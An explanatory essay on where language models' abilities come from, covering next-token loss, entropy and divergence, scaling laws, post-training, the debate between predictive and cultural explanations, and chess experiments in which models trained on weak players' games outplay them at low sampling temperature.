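# Next-token prediction and training data: where language models' abilities come from

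## What next-token prediction asks of a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (usually a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers build one by running trillions of words through it and adjusting its internal numbers (parameters, or weights) until the probabilities fit the text. During this first and longest phase, called pretraining, they score the model only on its predictions. Yet the finished models can translate between languages, write working programs and play chess, and researchers disagree about where such abilities come from. Some attribute them to the pressure to predict, others to the human culture recorded in the text, which a model passes on. To choose between these explanations, we need to know exactly what the training requires of a model, and that takes only a little mathematics.

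### Tokens and probabilities

Models read text as tokens, units that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most developers find their tokens with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, shortens the string to dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three but expand the vocabulary from three symbols to five.

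On a large body of internet text, the same procedure gives most common words their own token and splits rare ones. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 characters per token on web pages.

Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was", after which a model might assign high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This process is called sampling, and its temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens.

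### Scoring one prediction

Training text already contains the correct answer to each prediction, which is the token that comes next. The training software takes the probability the model gave that token and computes the loss as the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 10 bits for 1/1024, and zero if the model was certain of the correct token. The average over the text is the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining consists of small changes to the weights that reduce it.

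The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and logarithms turn products into sums, so lowering the total loss raises the probability the model gives the whole document.

Suppose that real writers follow "The food was" with "delicious" half the time, "expensive" a quarter of the time and "bland" a quarter of the time. Call these true frequencies P. A model that gives exactly these probabilities still has some loss, because a particular writer's choice can't be predicted with certainty. Its average loss is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the entropy of P, the lowest average loss any model can achieve.

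A worse model, Q, might give "delicious" 1/4, "expensive" 1/4 and "bland" 1/2. Its average loss is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average loss added by predicting with Q when the next word is drawn from P.

The split holds in general. For any outcome x, log 1/Q(x) equals log 1/P(x) plus log P(x)/Q(x). Averaging over outcomes as often as they really occur gives

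H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log 1/Q(x)

= Σ P(x) log 1/P(x) + Σ P(x) log P(x)/Q(x)

= H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, H(P) the entropy of the data and D(P‖Q) the divergence. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives it in the same few lines. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P agree. The entropy does not depend on the model at all.

Nobody knows the entropy of English, however, and a model's loss gives only an upper bound. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text, and he interpreted his results as levelling off once a guesser had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with four language models and found that the loss per character on web text was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. So some of what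 looks like the writer's free choice within a single sentence can be predicted from text pages earlier. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also points out that a high loss on one word may come from an unpredictable writer or from a poor model, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

### What a perfect learner would do

An ideal learner has unlimited text, can represent any set of probabilities, and is trained by a procedure that always finds the minimum of the loss. The divergence is the only part of the loss it can reduce, and it reduces that to zero. Baptista and colleagues state that such a learner therefore recovers the true next-token probabilities exactly.

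The perfect learner would misspell words and get sums wrong as often as people do, and its translations would be good or bad in the same proportions as those on the web. The formula has no term for whether a translation is good or a sum is correct. It also doesn't require language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) uses the same next-token loss for jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions.

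If language models were perfect learners, their abilities would all come from the training data, and each would appear as often as it does in that data. Real models differ from perfect learners in two ways.

Language models are finite. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the final loss of many training runs with the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, the second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by stopping after D tokens. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) makes a related split in theory, dividing the excess loss into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part due to a limited class of models. A finite model cannot keep a separate entry for every possible text, so it has to represent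 text more compactly, and the loss does not determine how it does this.

People usually give models texts that nobody has written before. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that even in a collection of about a billion chess games, most middlegame positions after move 16 occur only once. The divergence formula weights every term by P(x), so where P(x) is zero, the model can produce anything without increasing the divergence.

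In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then prompted the model with openings such as abaa, which break the rule about order and so never occur in the data. The model still completed the string so that the counts matched 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. Two further models, one given extra helpful examples and the other extra misleading ones, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but scored very differently on the broken ones. Because all three models had the same loss, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the first model's success to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others.

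Reizinger and colleagues also address the objection that hardly any real text has a probability of exactly zero. For a simplified kind of data, they prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still fail at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. This is possible because long prompts full of examples are so rare that failing on them barely raises the loss. The proof shows that such a model exists, though not that training would ever find it, and trained models do learn in context. But it does mean that low loss alone cannot explain why they do.

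### After pretraining

A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then apply post-training, a shorter phase that turns the base model into something people can use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then made several variants from the resulting base models, including one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly.

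Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the pretraining total. Post-training's share is larger by other measures. The largest Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days to build, and post-training took another 9, partly because the team ran each stage several times. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computing power to devote to reinforcement learning grows with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

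The two main kinds of post-training use different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, a procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The procedure can directly reward a skill, such as answering correctly or completing a search. It is therefore reasonable to be surprised by abilities the objective doesn't specify only when they come from pretraining.

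The phases have also become harder to tell apart. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text from the team's own pipelines. A later stage, which still uses the next-token loss, adds records of models carrying out tasks with tools. A base model built this way may have been trained on many worked examples of the tasks people later test it on.

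### Three meanings of "beyond the objective"

The weakest claim is that a model does tasks its training objective doesn't specify. This is true of almost everything a base model can do, since the objective specifies no tasks. Prediction itself is a separate skill, and people are poor at it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time, and a model with about a thousandth of its parameters beat every participant. The gap was much smaller on tokens that are whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with word fragments may explain part of it. Still, models were much better than people at prediction while they were worse at answering questions and writing code. How skill at prediction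 produces skill at the tasks people care about therefore needs explaining.

A stronger claim is that a model outperforms every source of its data. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, which they define as the model earning a higher average reward on some test than the best single expert who produced the training examples. They prove that a perfect learner cannot achieve this in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given example. Such a learner reproduces the average of its sources, which cannot score higher than the best of them. Transcendence therefore requires a change to that average, such as a low sampling temperature, which turns it into a majority vote.

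The strongest claim is that a model produces results found nowhere in its training data. Outscoring every source in that data does not show this. Zhang and colleagues say of their own work that removing other people's errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes questions that need two facts, where one expert knows only the first and another knows only the second. Both facts appear in the training text, but the combined answer does not. Whether that answer counts as a new result depends on how strictly one defines novelty, since a proof is also, in a sense, a combination of known steps.

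### Testing what contributes

A model needs both text and an objective to learn, so neither can be the sole source of an ability, just as neither length nor width alone determines a field's area. We can still ask how much an ability changes when one of them changes and the other is held fixed. The question "Data or objective?" also leaves out a third contributor, which appears in the loss formula. P comes from the data and the logarithm from the objective, but Q comes from a model with a particular architecture and size.

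Comparisons between real models rarely isolate one of the three. Two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, used the same objective and the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The objective cannot explain the difference, and a smaller model should, if anything, do worse, so the extra text is the most likely cause, though the team also made small changes to the optimiser and the mix of sources. The objective still contributed, because the extra text helped through the model's training to predict it.

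A cleaner test keeps the objective fixed and changes the data. Abreu and colleagues generated paragraphs about fictional people and places from simulated experts whose mistakes were independent, then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on those paragraphs. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on 100 experts got more than 80% right if it always gave its most likely answer. Accuracy fell with fewer experts. Because the model and the loss stayed the same, the difference came from the variety of the sources.

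Researchers can also keep the data and change the objective. Diffusion language models, for instance, learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. If a model trained this way still has an ability, next-token prediction is not essential to it. But objectives differ in how much text they need, so an ability that disappears under the new objective may only need more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla results do for the same amount of compute, with a correspondingly smaller model.

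The remaining option is to withhold material, such as everything written after a certain date or every document on a subject, and see what the model can no longer do. This works only if the experimenter knows what the model was trained on, and outsiders do not know this for most commercial systems. Ettinger and colleagues describe how badly results can mislead without that knowledge, since reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as learning with correct ones if the test questions have slipped into the earlier training data. Before running their own reinforcement learning experiments, they therefore removed any overlap between the problems they used and the base model's training data.

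## Two explanations: the pressure to predict and the culture in the text

Experiments like these can help decide between the two explanations only where they imply different results. Supporters of both agree on a good deal, including that text on the web contains much more than its writers set out to teach, such as how objects fall, why friends quarrel and how to do long division. Supporters of the predictive explanation think a model has to work these things out to predict the text well, while supporters of the cultural explanation think people had already worked them out and the model passes on the results.

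### The last fraction of a bit

The best-known statement of the predictive explanation is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen published after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He follows a model through training and describes what it must learn at each stage to lower its loss. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, since a byte has 256 possible values. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to about 5 bits. Learning vocabulary and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it below 3. Near 2 bits, the model has to get relations between words right, such as placing Jefferson's presidency after Washington's, and whole sentences begin to make sense.

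From then on the gains are tiny. Branwen imagines a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one extra bit on the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, yet it hardly affects the loss. Other mistakes affect it even less. A character may be alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, or an essay may wander from its argument, and Branwen estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, because by that stage a model can improve only by following causes, motives and arguments.

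Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the same point with a detective story. On the last page the detective announces that the culprit is, and the next word is a name. To give that name a high probability, a model seems to need to have followed the clues. (It could also do fairly well by knowing the genre, in which the first suspect is rarely guilty. That would be cultural knowledge, and the loss on a single word can't tell the two apart.)

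Branwen argues that a model memorises at first. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is the easier way to start. But the web has far more sums than any model can store. With enough data and a large enough network, the general method eventually becomes a more efficient way to lower the loss than memorising. If the network is too small or the data too narrow, the model keeps relying on shortcuts. The predictive explanation therefore also depends on highly varied data.

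Branwen calls the argument logically impeccable but says it long struck him as a magic trick. Learning to reason this way might have taken more text than exists, or networks might have spent all their capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 changed his mind, but he still could not say which abilities a given fall in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who could. This is a weakness, because an explanation that identifies the necessary skills only after they appear is hard to test. Another weakness is that a model can come very close to perfect prediction without a skill that barely affects the loss, as Reizinger and colleagues proved for in-context learning. A very good predictor may therefore not understand the detective story, even though a perfect one would have to.

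### Predicting people and being one

A common objection is that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply pairs of primes, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees each product first and has to find its factors, which is extremely hard. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to record what happened in the laboratory, while a model has to predict it.

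Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One reply to the post calls this a type error because brains also make predictions, for instance about the signals that will arrive from the retina, and predicting those perfectly would also take more than human ability. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires specifying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that learning to imitate people can't produce abilities that people lack. That narrower argument works, because the loss keeps falling as prediction improves, whether or not a model has already surpassed the writers. But an incentive to acquire a skill doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it in training, and Yudkowsky says that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers this way.

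A model that can predict a person's mistakes will also make them when it continues that person's text, which Yudkowsky compares to an actress playing someone less capable than she is. A base model's writing may therefore understate what it can do, and a poor test score doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. But this also lets supporters of the predictive explanation always appeal to hidden abilities, unless they say how to bring them out.

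### How well people predict

Branwen measures language models against people. He puts people's loss at about 0.7 bits per character, within Shannon's estimated range, and treats the gap between the model's loss and theirs as the understanding the model still lacks. A 2022 test by Shlegeris and colleagues casts doubt on that standard, because people guessed the next token of web text correctly much less often than small models did. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours, and all still scored between 26% and 32%.

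Counting correct guesses doesn't quite measure the loss, but people can't write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment with 54 participants. In each comparison, a participant saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one from GPT-2 small, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99% for how likely one candidate was to be the original. The researchers used 1,640 comparisons to estimate people's loss over the whole vocabulary. The estimated loss was worse than that of a model with 117 million parameters. Some of the difference may be due to the method, since there were only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at stating exact probabilities.

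A model of that size could not reliably keep a story consistent, let alone solve a murder. So a model can have a lower average loss than a person without understanding text as a person does. Small models can gain their lead in other ways, for example by estimating how often rare names occur. Models also have to spread probability over every plausible continuation, whereas a writer needs to find only one. Branwen's condition was stricter, however. He asked what we should say of a model that predicted as well as a person on every string, which an average over web text doesn't test. The experiment also doesn't show that small models understand text better than people do, or that prediction can't lead to understanding. It compares people with models that are already trained, so it can't show how those models acquired any of their abilities.

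### Writing, prices and language models

The cultural explanation starts with the fact that humans have always depended on learning from one another, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Speech, writing, print and internet search, which they call cultural technologies, each made it easier to use what other people had found out.

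Farrell and colleagues also compare language models to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many producers and buyers know into one number. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but people can act on it without knowing how the goods are made. In their account, a language model does something similar for text. Its probabilities are an incomplete summary of an enormous body of writing, and a prompt lets someone search that summary or rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The chatbot also depends on the workers who rated its answers during post-training. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithms, though powerful, are "not really the key" to the models' success.

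Unlike the people who wrote its books, a library can't observe a changing world, form new ideas about it, revise them when the evidence goes against them or choose new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models also lack these abilities and that making the models bigger won't supply them. They expect a model to be most accurate in situations that are common in its data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

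Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2026) gives the statistical reason. Fitting a model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations in return for better ones in common situations. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect language models to be very good at translating between the jargons of different military services. They expect models to be much worse at finding the one original suggestion among thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, because an original suggestion doesn't fit the common patterns.

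Branwen relies on the same fact about averages. Rare and difficult cases contribute little to the loss, so a model learns them last. He thinks that a model will learn them with enough training, and that intelligence develops at this stage. Farrell and Shalizi think that every statistical model will continue to sacrifice accuracy on some of them. They disagree with Branwen about how far training gets, which experiments can examine.

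In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) argues more bluntly that language models are a new form of information retrieval and do not reason or plan. They can still answer a prompt that nobody has written before, because training teaches them which contexts to treat as alike. He calls this smoothing. Much of culture consists of formulas, from the layout of a scientific paper to the phrases of an oral epic, and Shalizi thinks the models have learned nearly all of them. He also doubts that the transformer is essential, and would like someone to give the same resources to a language model based on Lempel–Ziv, a classic method of compressing files.

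"Smoothing" is a broad term, though. Suppose a model has never seen 3,817 + 2,946 but gets 6,763 by treating it as similar to other sums, and can add any two numbers correctly this way. Shalizi could call that smoothing over past examples, and Branwen could call it addition. The word "retrieval" becomes misleading once the rule for what counts as similar mostly determines the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related objection that, at the level of description where a language model only predicts tokens, a person only predicts the next sensation.

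In a footnote from April 2025, Shalizi wrote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could, but that he wasn't sure whether cultural traditions do. He added that if large models do, he had no idea what those things might be. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are obvious candidates.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested the difference between imitation and innovation directly by giving children, adults and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses but is no help here, and a teapot, whose round base can be traced. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The models came close to them at recognising which objects normally go together, but fell further behind at choosing the object that would solve the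 problem.

One would expect this pattern if models mainly reproduce associations found in text. But the models were from 2023, and their failure may reflect their size or training as much as any limit on what text can teach. A fair repeat would need new puzzles, because the teapot answer has been on the web for years and a current model could get it right by remembering it.

### Why text and not video

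If the pressure to predict were enough, models should learn a great deal from video. Videos show objects falling, breaking and disappearing behind one another, and predicting the next frame seems to require some grasp of physics. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) observed that text and video are both abundant online and that models can learn from either by predicting what comes next. Yet language models had found uses throughout the economy, while video models were still used mostly in entertainment. Yang and colleagues saw this as an opportunity researchers had neglected.

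The roboticist Sergey Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, attributes the difference to what the data record. A model trained on video has to learn what matters in the world it is shown, whereas text comes from people who have already worked that out. Someone who explains why a bridge collapsed, for example, has already picked out the relevant facts and put the reasoning in order. Levine describes language-model training as an extremely indirect way of scanning human brains to make a crude copy of human thinking. The model gets the products of human learning without having to discover how humans learn. He therefore warns that even if a simple algorithm produces something that resembles a mind, it doesn't follow that the brain uses a similarly simple one.

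Levine credits the models with more ability than Shalizi does. A library holds people's conclusions, but even a crude copy of their thinking could be applied to questions nobody has written about.

Results from video have improved since. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes findings that Veo 3, Google's 2025 video generator, showed early signs of visual reasoning, such as solving mazes and symmetry puzzles one frame at a time. It was clearly better than Veo 2, but models built for a particular task still outperformed it. So video can teach some reasoning, though Veo 3 is not a pure test because it takes written instructions and must have learned from language too. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun still says learning from unlabelled video is much harder than learning from text.

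Part of the difficulty may come from the training objective. *Predictive Structure*, a project at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that generated videos often look perfect but behave wrongly. For example, an object goes behind a hand and comes back as something else. The project attributes this to diffusion training, in which a model learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. This rewards accurate pixels, and most pixels show texture, lighting and background. To fix the problem without new video, the project uses a separate model, which has learned to predict how scenes change, to guide the generator's post-training.

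If they are right, Levine's comparison changes the objective as well as the data, so the data alone can't explain the weaker results from video. If Branwen's argument is right, we should also expect slow progress from video. A model trained on text learns spelling and common phrases fairly soon, and then has to learn something deeper to improve. With video, it can keep reducing its loss for a very long time by predicting leaves and shadows more accurately. The weak results from video so far therefore fit both explanations.

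A hypothesis from a team at MIT, reported by Quanta Magazine, rivals Levine's idea that training on text works by copying minds. The team proposes that models trained on different kinds of data are developing similar internal representations because words and images reflect the same world. On this view, text is valuable for what it reveals about the world, and human minds are only how that information got into the text. But human minds represent the world too, so a model that copied human thinking would also come to resemble a good vision model. The similarity between models therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

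### "Your dataset, nothing else"

Levine compares different kinds of data, but engineers more often train many models on the same data. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker, who had been at OpenAI for almost a year, reports that his training runs looked alike however he adjusted the settings, and that the models approximated their data in astonishing detail. In the passage that Willison quotes, Betker says that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point. He concludes that a model's behaviour is determined by its dataset and "nothing else", including its architecture, settings and optimiser.

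This is an engineer's impression from long experience. It conflicts less with the predictive explanation than it seems to, because Betker's list of things that don't matter doesn't include the training objective. Large enough models that minimise the same loss on the same data should approach the same probabilities, as perfect learners would. They may still differ on prompts unlike anything in the data, as the models of Reizinger and colleagues did.

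Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* extends the claim to the history of the field by attributing each major advance to a new source of data. The first was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, followed by the text of the web, human ratings of models' answers, and most recently verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, which check whether an answer is correct. Verifiers don't fit the cultural explanation well, because a compiler, though built by people, will accept a working program that no person has written before.

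### What each explanation predicts

The cultural claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, models only transmit what people wrote, perhaps in a new arrangement. Shalizi comes close to this when he calls models information retrieval. Farrell and colleagues don't quite hold it, since they think models might reveal patterns in human culture that no individual has seen. In the weak form, the data determine which abilities appear, whether or not the data came from people. Betker and Freethink defend something like this.

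The weak form is compatible with the predictive explanation. The data would determine what there is to learn, and the pressure to predict would explain why a model learns it instead of memorising examples. The strong form is incompatible with the predictive explanation, because it implies that the model works out nothing new. The table shows what we would expect in each kind of case if a given claim were true. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules.

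| What changes | Predictive explanation | Strong cultural claim | Weak data claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess model learns only from weaker players | It can outplay them, because predicting them takes a grasp of the game | It can't exceed what those players know between them | It outplays them if their games together contain enough information |
| The training text ends at an early date | General skills survive, and the model may work out some later ideas | The model has only the knowledge and skills of that period | Skills that old text rarely demonstrates are weak or missing |
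| Researchers remove documents on one subject | The skill often survives, because predicting other text requires it too | The skill goes with the documents | The loss of skill depends on how much those documents taught |
| The model trains on DNA or cellular automata | General skills can develop without human text | No skill that normally comes from human writing develops | Skills develop if the data have the right structure |
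| A different objective replaces next-token prediction | Skills survive if the new objective demands equally good prediction | Skills survive if the model still absorbs the text | Skills survive, given enough training |
| The model grows while the data stay the same | New skills appear as the loss falls | The model reproduces the text more faithfully but gains no new kind of skill | Growth helps until the model fits the data |
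| Reinforcement learning follows pretraining | It can build on skills that prediction developed | It only brings out what the text contained | It adds skills if the rewards carry new information |

Data that nobody wrote, such as genomes, are the best test of the strong claim because they contain no author's reasoning for a model to pass on. By contrast, a chess model that outplays the people whose games it was trained on may only be combining their best moves, and a model trained on old books may find an apparently modern idea in a forgotten book.

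## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Chess is a convenient test of whether a model can outperform the players it learned from, because rating systems put people and programs on the same scale. Lichess, a free chess server, gives its average player a rating of about 1500. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 450 above an opponent should score about 93% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point.

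Researchers noticed the effect before they had a theory of it. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine neural networks that they trained on 100 million Lichess games to predict the move a person would make. Each network learned from players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900, and played better than they did. The team's explanation was that playing against Maia 1100 is like playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues report that Maia 1100 consistently plays at around 1500, and name it as the main inspiration for their own experiment.

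### Training on weak players' games

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets by discarding games with players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each. The models learned only from game transcripts, which they were trained to predict one character at a time. Each transcript listed the moves, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and ended with the result. The models never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board, and nothing prevented them from writing an illegal move.

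To rate the models, the team had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. Those settings had ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140, based on earlier matches against Maia on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always writes the most likely character, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The team later estimated the first model's rating at closer to 1450, still far above anyone in its training set. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 never clearly beat its cap.

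### Why imitation alone can't beat the best player

The first two results are cases of transcendence. To define it formally, Zhang and colleagues treat each player as a rule that gives a probability to every move in every position. Call these rules f₁ to fₖ. Let R(f) be the average reward a rule earns on some set of test positions, where the reward might be the chance of winning after the move. Let f̂ be the model that minimises the cross-entropy loss on the players' moves. Transcendence means that

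R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum is over all the players. Here f̂ is a perfect learner, and every position in the data is equally likely to come with any player's move.

Under these assumptions, the model learns the plain average of the players' probabilities. Drawing a move from that average is the same as picking a player at random before each move and doing what that player would do. The expected reward is therefore the average of the players' rewards:

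R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator's expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that every player has equal weight in every position. If endgame specialists supplied most of the endgame moves, the weights would change from position to position and the proof would fail. Zhang and colleagues left that case for later work.

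Lowering the temperature changes how the model chooses moves without further training. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, but as τ approaches zero, both give all the probability to the likeliest move, so the average becomes a majority vote. They prove that transcendence occurs at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the likeliest move earns more than the best player does.

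Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a beginner who plays in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. They all shout suggestions, and he plays the loudest one. Each player would blunder several times in a game, but most of them rarely blunder on the same move.

### Three players with different bad habits

Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time, and each otherwise plays a different favourite blunder. The best move earns 1 and a blunder earns 0, so each player scores 0.4 on average. The averaged model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.6/3 = 0.2. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it also scores 0.4 on average.

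At a temperature of 0.25, we raise each probability to the fourth power. The best move gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each of the three blunders gets 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, for a total of 0.0304. After rescaling, the best move has a probability of 0.0256/0.0304, or about 84%, so the model plays it more than twice as often as any of the players.

Lowering the temperature in the same way for one player alone makes the play worse. That player chooses the best move with probability 0.4 and the blunder with probability 0.6. The fourth powers are 0.0256 and 0.1296, so the probability of the best move falls to about 16%, and it approaches zero as the temperature drops further. The same happens if all three players favour the same blunder.

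| Favourite blunders | Best move at temperature 1 | At 0.25 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Two players share one | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| All three share one | 40% | 16% | 0% |

The number of people making the errors doesn't affect what the model learns. A single player who finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over three blunders produces the same probabilities as the three players with different habits. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for one expert who usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. The argument requires errors that differ from one another, as they often do when many people make them.

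The chess models chose characters rather than whole moves, so the vote in the experiment was only approximately a vote on moves. Suppose three knight moves have probabilities of 15% each and a queen move has 40%. The most likely first character is then N, which stands for a knight, so the model plays a knight move even though the queen move is the most popular.

### Where the extra strength came from

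If the theory is right, lowering the temperature should help most when a weak player might blunder. To check this, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games in which the model capped at 1000, run at near-zero temperature, played against Stockfish's level 1. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

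The low temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to just under 40% on average. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The benefit was uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions, as we would expect if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders. The model made 38 moves in a typical game, so a gain of about two points per move can add up.

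By these figures, the model had become much steadier but was still a weak player. It chose Stockfish's top move only about 30% of the time, and it would lose to Stockfish level 1 more often than it would win.

### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If stronger players tend to have the same weaknesses, a vote among them won't remove those weaknesses.

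They tested this by measuring how much players' moves varied in the same position. They sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, roughly 2,700 to 3,200 per set. For each position, they computed the entropy of the moves played and divided it by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. The average fell as the rating cap rose, so the data for the 1500 model was indeed less varied. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. There are usually many more ways to do a task tolerably than perfectly, so mediocre performers differ more from one another.

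This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Positions with more than 100 recorded moves come mostly from openings and endgames, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where players can also blunder. Entropy also measures only how much players agree, so it is low both when they all find the right move and when they all fall into the same trap.

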